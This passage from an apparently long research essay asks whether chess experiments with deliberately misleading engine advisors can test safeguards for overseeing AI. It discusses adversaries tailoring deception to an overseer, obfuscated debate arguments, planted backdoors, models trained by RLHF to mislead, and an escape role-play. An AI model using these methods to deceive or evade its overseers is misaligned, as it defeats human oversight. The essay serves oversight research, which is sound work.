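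The experimenter should check that participants understand the setup. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* gave people two attempts at a short quiz after the tutorial and excluded the 12 who failed both. In the second Deception Chess game, asking how many liars there were would have revealed the misunderstanding before the first move.

At the end of the game, participants should say which advice they distrusted and how confident they are before anyone reveals the answer. Zane forgot to arrange this in the first game, and before it was over, Adam admitted that he was lying. Alex, who was 70 percent confident in aphyer, was therefore apparently choosing between only two people, so a guess would have been right half the time.

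After that, the experimenter should tell them which recommendations were misleading and show the best move and the refutation for each. Willis did much of this for his reader. Correction matters in a chess experiment because the justifications use real principles to support losing moves, and players who aren't corrected may keep using that reasoning in their own games. The experimenter should also let participants withdraw their data once they know the experiment's purpose, and can ask them not to discuss the positions until everyone has finished.

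## How well do engine-selected errors stand in for a capable adversary's?

Experimenters use engine-selected losing moves to learn how people would cope with an adaptive adversary, one that chooses its errors to deceive a particular overseer and changes method when caught. A fixed filter for plausible losing moves does neither, but using one gives an experiment strengths that most experiments on supervising AI systems lack.

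The most important feature of this setup is a real gap in ability between the engine and the judge. Experimenters often create the gap by handicapping the judge. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) observe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that earlier tests of methods such as debate mostly used multiple-choice questions about short stories that the judges hadn't read. An amateur can't close the gap with an engine the way those judges could have, by reading the story.

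The designer also picks each error for its effect on people and knows how much it lowers the expected score. A company that suspects its AI system of sabotaging research would usually know neither which errors were deliberate nor how much harm they did. Finally, the honest advisor can run on the same engine as the misleading one, so if people follow the misleading advisor, it can't be because it is the better player.

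### What a capable adversary could do differently

A filter built on a model of players rated 1500 selects moves that fool the average player at that level, which can be much less effective than choosing moves for one person. For example, half of these players might overlook quiet retreats while the other half misjudge pawn structures. If the designer has one losing move to exploit each weakness, and each move fools 80 percent of the players with that weakness and 20 percent of the others, then either move fools 50 percent of players overall. An adversary that knew its overseer's weakness could choose the matching move and succeed 80 percent of the time.

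A designer can make up some of that difference, since researchers can now fit a human move model to one player from about 20 games. But those games only show how the person plays without advice, not which arguments convince them or how long they stay suspicious after a bad recommendation. An AI system that had worked with the same overseer for months could have learned both.

The filter also keeps the same thresholds after an advisee has learned to recognise its moves. The designer can compensate by manually checking which moves people rejected and changing the filter before the next session. McAleese and colleagues did something similar with programming errors. They paid contractors to insert bugs that an AI reviewer would miss, and twice replaced the reviewer with a newer one. The Go experiments suggest that such updates matter, because an adversary that had stopped working against KataGo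 became effective again after a little retraining. A test that uses only one filter is therefore easier for a safeguard to pass than one in which the adversary adapts.

A misleading chess advisor wants the advisee to lose, and every step towards that goal lowers the evaluation. A real adversary might want something narrower. Miller and colleagues suggest an advisor whose only aim is to have the advisee capture the opponent's queen. It would recommend exchanging queens whenever possible, which would usually do no harm, and its other advice could be excellent. A designer could build such an advisor by having it recommend the move most likely to lead to the capture, among those that lower the expected score by less than 0.05. The advisee's results would barely suffer, so an experimenter who looked only at wins and losses would miss the manipulation.

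Chess advisees also know that the advisor may well be hostile. People who use an AI system at work may have had no warning, or may have heard the same warning every day for a year without seeing it come true. They would probably be easier to mislead than a volunteer who expects a trick within the hour. Experimenters shouldn't hide the risk from participants, but they can make bad advice rarer, although the experiment then takes much longer. If one recommendation in a hundred is misleading, collecting 170 misleading ones takes 17,000 positions, or more than 1,400 hours at five minutes each.

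An engine has no skill at persuasion, whereas a capable AI system might be superhuman at both chess and persuasion. A language model can supply much of the missing persuasive skill, since AI systems have already shifted people's opinions more than elite debaters did. But when the work is divided between two programs, the search that finds the losing move takes no account of the advisee's doubts, and the language model that answers those doubts may not understand the refutation it has to hide. A single system with both skills could choose a move because it already had a good answer to the obvious question about it. Miller and colleagues accept that their proposal would not prepare people for an oracle that could "hack its human controllers' brains" and get them to act against their own interests, a limit that no chess advisor can remove.

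The last difference is that a chess player sees the whole position, knows every legal move and usually finds out within a few turns whether a move was bad. A flaw in a research plan may take years to appear, and the overseer may never see the information that would reveal it. Testing the advisee on single positions without feedback removes the quick consequences, but the advisee still knows all the rules and options.

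Miller and colleagues propose other tasks that come closer. In one, the advisee designs the cheapest bridge that will survive a simulated load, and the misleading advisor suggests changes that look like improvements but hide a flaw. In another, the advisee chooses the inputs of a mathematical function and can only estimate the output. These tasks lack the millions of recorded human decisions that make it possible to predict which chess moves people find plausible. Unlike a losing chess move, a deliberately defective bridge design could also cause harm outside the task if a civil engineer mistook it for a real one.

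### Flaws that neither side can find

In all the chess experiments so far, an honest advisor with an engine could have pointed to the error. But a capable adversary may be able to produce errors that even an equally capable honest system can't locate. Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem, as they describe in *Debate update* (2020), while testing AI debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable human judges between them. In their tests, people played both the debaters and the judges, and many of the questions were about physics.

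The dishonest debaters could often build what Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument. It has many steps, only a few of which are false. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which steps are false. The honest debater can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere and that any given step is unlikely to contain it.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number. A quick test shows that it is a product of smaller primes without finding them. A dishonest debater who wants to deny this picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one claim must be false, but if the honest debater could reliably tell which, they could factor the number, which is far harder than knowing that factors exist.

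A judge might find this argument suspicious, since checking a proof of the test is much easier than factoring. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart from honest ones. To construct one, the dishonest debater looks for a claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if it is wrong. The claim must also support the answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater then defends that claim the same way, and so on. Nobody has to plant the error deliberately, so the dishonest debater can't give away its location.

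Honest arguments can be just as long as dishonest ones. Every step the judge checks in an honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in a dishonest one. In a pair of honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano partly worked out, the largest disagreement over a final step was between about 100 percent and 96 percent. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a step to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

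Two full-strength chess engines will rarely end up in this situation. If a move loses, an engine usually finds the refutation in seconds, and the honest advisor can show it on the board. In the debate over h3 and h4, the error was hidden only from the judge, so the honest side had an easier task than it would have had against a true obfuscated argument.

Some chess positions come closer, because an engine's neural network may rate a position as clearly better for Black when no short sequence of moves demonstrates it. The honest advisor then has the right answer but no argument that an amateur can check. Similarly, Barnes and Christiano say human experts are often justified in being 90 percent confident of something they couldn't prove to a layperson step by step. The objections to Adam's Kh1 in the first Deception Chess game also lacked an argument that an amateur could check.

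An experimenter could create such cases on purpose by giving both advisors a deep evaluation of every move but no main lines, and limiting any search of their own to a depth well short of the refutation. Both advisors would know that the move loses but couldn't show why, while the experimenter would still have the full analysis as an answer key. No published chess experiment appears to have tried this.

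*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution that doesn't require the honest side to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, only gives each one a probability. The prover then has to pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that smaller claim until it reaches one the human judge can decide directly.

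A simplified example shows why this helps. Suppose an argument has a hundred steps, all of which must be true for the conclusion to hold, but exactly one is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each step a probability of 0.99 and the conclusion a probability of 0. If the prover bets at fair odds that one step's probability is too low, it gains 0.01 if that step is true and loses 0.99 if it is false. Since 99 of the 100 steps are true, its average gain is zero, so there is no reward for making the false argument.

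However, a dishonest estimator can give the same numbers when all hundred steps are true. Each probability is then wrong by only 0.01, so the honest prover has very little to object to, even though the conclusion has gone from certain to impossible. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the steps can't overturn the conclusion. For example, an argument from a hundred independent pieces of evidence is stable if any sixty of them would be enough. The researchers accept that the method rejects true claims with no stable argument, because it can't distinguish true claims from false ones when both rest on unstable arguments.

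They prove that, under their assumptions, an honest estimator can on average hold its own against a false argument without needing much more computing power than the prover. Three of the co-authors found an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, caused by its definition of stability, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

Chess calculation is a poor fit for this method because a single overlooked reply can turn a win into a loss. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes said she understood the definition to exclude any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. Strategic claims should fit better when they rest on several independent features of a position. For example, "Black's king is unsafe" may remain true even if one of the reasons for it is wrong.

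Barnes admired the mathematics but doubted that it should change anyone's view much on whether obfuscation is a problem, or that it solved the examples in her original post. Irving agreed with her first point and added that experiments since then had been too weak in various ways to detect the problem. He also said the method assumes two debaters with similar abilities and knowledge. If the prover is a stronger or very different model, he expects it to find arguments that the estimator can't defend against. Chess experimenters can make the debaters similar by giving both sides the same engine.

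Judges who make systematic mistakes are a further weakness. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists as an open problem whether the estimator can stop a debate from reaching questions that exploit such mistakes. Plausible losing moves provide many such questions, each with a known answer. Chess experiments may therefore be more useful for studying biased judges than obfuscated arguments.

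### Planted, prompted and trained errors

Researchers outside chess have produced misleading errors in several ways, and their results give some idea of how much the origin of an error matters. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI had contractors add subtle bugs to programs written by ChatGPT and check that an AI reviewer missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. This check is much like the filter for losing moves, but it uses the reviewer instead of a model of human players.

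The planted bugs were more serious on average than naturally occurring ones, and harder for people to find. They were also unlike the mistakes that language models normally make. However, the natural bugs came from programs in which a person had already noticed a problem, so they were bound to be fairly easy to find. Natural bugs that nobody had noticed might have been as hard to find as the planted ones.

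Such errors certainly existed. McAleese and colleagues ran their AI reviewer, CriticGPT, on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a person had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person checked the answer with the report in hand, and in 24 percent of cases found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. Second reviewers without a report found such a fault only 6 percent of the time. Most of these answers weren't programs.

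Training on planted bugs still helped reviewers find natural ones. Reviewers that McAleese and colleagues trained without planted bugs did much worse on both kinds of bug, at least according to automated grading. They suspect this was because people agree more about the quality of a review when they know which bug it should have found. The answer key in chess offers the same benefit.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied errors that nobody planted or asked for. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. If people sometimes reward convincing wrong answers, the model may learn to write more of them. Wen and colleagues trained small models on questions about long texts and on programming problems, then gave people three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes for each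 program.

Training hardly made the models more accurate, but people approved their output more often. In one version of the reading task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41 to 65 percent. In programming it rose by 18 percentage points. The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people ran.

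Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had been nearly perfect at recognising a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed programs when given a secret signal, but it did no better than chance on the models trained with RLHF. If that result holds up, success at catching planted deception would be a poor guide to catching deception that arises by itself, and engine-selected errors would have the same limitation.

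The evidence is now much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very easy for a model to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. They acknowledge that this evidence is partial, but think the bugs are serious enough to threaten the conclusions anyway. They add in their forum post that the results provide little evidence about standard training, which relies on feedback from annotators rather than users.

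The bugs were in the training, so the people in the study may really have been fooled as often as Wen and colleagues reported. But the bugs make it doubtful whether ordinary training makes models misleading in this way. They also make the detector's failure uncertain, because Wen and colleagues tested it on models from the faulty setup. The dispute doesn't affect cases where researchers reward deception on purpose, as they did with the sneaky provers.

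The easiest method is to instruct a model to deceive. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) did this in four games between a deceiver and an overseer, with language models of many strengths in both roles. In one game, the deceiver had to add a backdoor to a program so that it still passed its normal tests but gave a wrong answer to an input the deceiver chose. The overseer had to decide whether the program was suspicious.

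Stronger models won this game more often as deceivers, but only because more of their backdoors worked. Among working backdoors, those written by stronger models were no more likely to go undetected. In two of the other games, a debate and a role-play in which an AI system tries to escape from a company, stronger models were hardly any better than weaker ones as deceivers, but they were better as overseers.

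These results are not reassuring, because the models were not deceiving as well as they could. Engels and colleagues prompted the models to deceive, which they list as a limitation. They say that training models to behave as adversaries over time would be more realistic, but they couldn't do this because many of the models were proprietary. A model that is excellent at programming may have had no practice at hiding a backdoor, so training could sharply improve its ability to deceive. In chess, a designer can keep improving the selection of losing moves by testing them on people, without waiting for a model that is good at deception.

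The same limitation affects that study's headline estimates. Engels and colleagues estimated that when the deceiver was 400 points stronger in general ability, on a scale like chess ratings, oversight would succeed 51.7 percent of the time in debate, where guessing succeeds half the time, and between 9.4 and 13.5 percent of the time in the other games. If trained deceivers are better than prompted ones, even these figures are too high.

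### Which conclusions carry over

A capable adversary could use the same filter as an engine-based advisor and improve on it in all the ways described above. A safeguard that fails against the filter should therefore fail against the adversary too, so failure in chess seems to be strong evidence that a safeguard is weak. Success seems to be only weak evidence of safety, because a safeguard that works against the filter may still fail against something more flexible. Miller and colleagues warned in 2020 that AI developers might outsmart a chess oracle and conclude that they could safely handle a far more powerful one.

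The strength of the asymmetry depends on how often a good safeguard would fail in chess anyway. Consider a safeguard such as letting advisees question the advisor, and assume even odds that it would work against a real adversary. Assume also that a safeguard that wouldn't work has a 60 percent chance of failing in the chess experiment. Bayes' rule then gives these results:

| Chance that a good safeguard fails in chess | Chance that the safeguard is bad, after a failure | Chance that it is good, after a success |
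|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 70% |
| 20% | 75% | 67% |
| 40% | 60% | 60% |

In the top row, a failure in chess is nearly conclusive, while a success is much weaker evidence. In the bottom row, neither result provides much evidence.

Several differences suggest that chess belongs below the top row. A chess player must move every turn, but someone supervising an AI system can often reject a proposal and do nothing. They can also try a plan on a small scale, ask a different system or spend another week on the question. Many real projects can survive several mistakes, while a single inaccurate move can lose a chess game. Amateurs may also fail because they can't picture a position six moves ahead, and that skill matters little when reviewing a research plan.

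An engine-based advisor has one advantage over a real adversary, which is an accurate evaluation of every move. An AI system trying to sabotage a drug trial or a piece of safety research would often have to guess whether a flaw would matter and whether later work would correct it. It might also hold back because being caught could end its chances for good, while a chess advisor that gives itself away loses only one game. In chess, a real adversary can therefore do everything the filter does, but this is less certain elsewhere.

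Experimenters can rule out some failures peculiar to chess by including a group that gets only honest advice. If advisees with the same safeguard handle honest advice well and fall only for the selected losing moves, the failure is more likely to occur outside chess, though it may still depend on how people look at a chessboard. Miller and colleagues would repeat the experiment in different kinds of games. Results that held across many games would be better grounds for expecting the same with a powerful AI system.

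The value of a success also depends on how well the engine-selected errors substitute for an adversary's. In the top row, a success raises the chance that the safeguard is good to only 70 percent, because bad safeguards pass the chess experiment 40 percent of the time. If a designer who adapted the filter to each advisee could make bad safeguards fail 90 percent of the time, without making good ones fail more often, a success would raise that chance to 90 percent. This improvement applies only to weaknesses that can appear in chess. No change to the filter would test a safeguard against flaws that the honest advisor can't find or against harm that takes years to appear.

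Comparisons between safeguards should carry over to other settings better than the rates at which people accept bad advice. If 55 percent of club players accept a losing move, we can infer almost nothing about how many programmers would accept a hidden bug. But in the small test on maths problems described earlier, a language model acting as judge became easier to mislead when it could question a single advisor. If chess players who can question their advisor also accept more losing moves than players who can't, the effect is probably not specific to chess.
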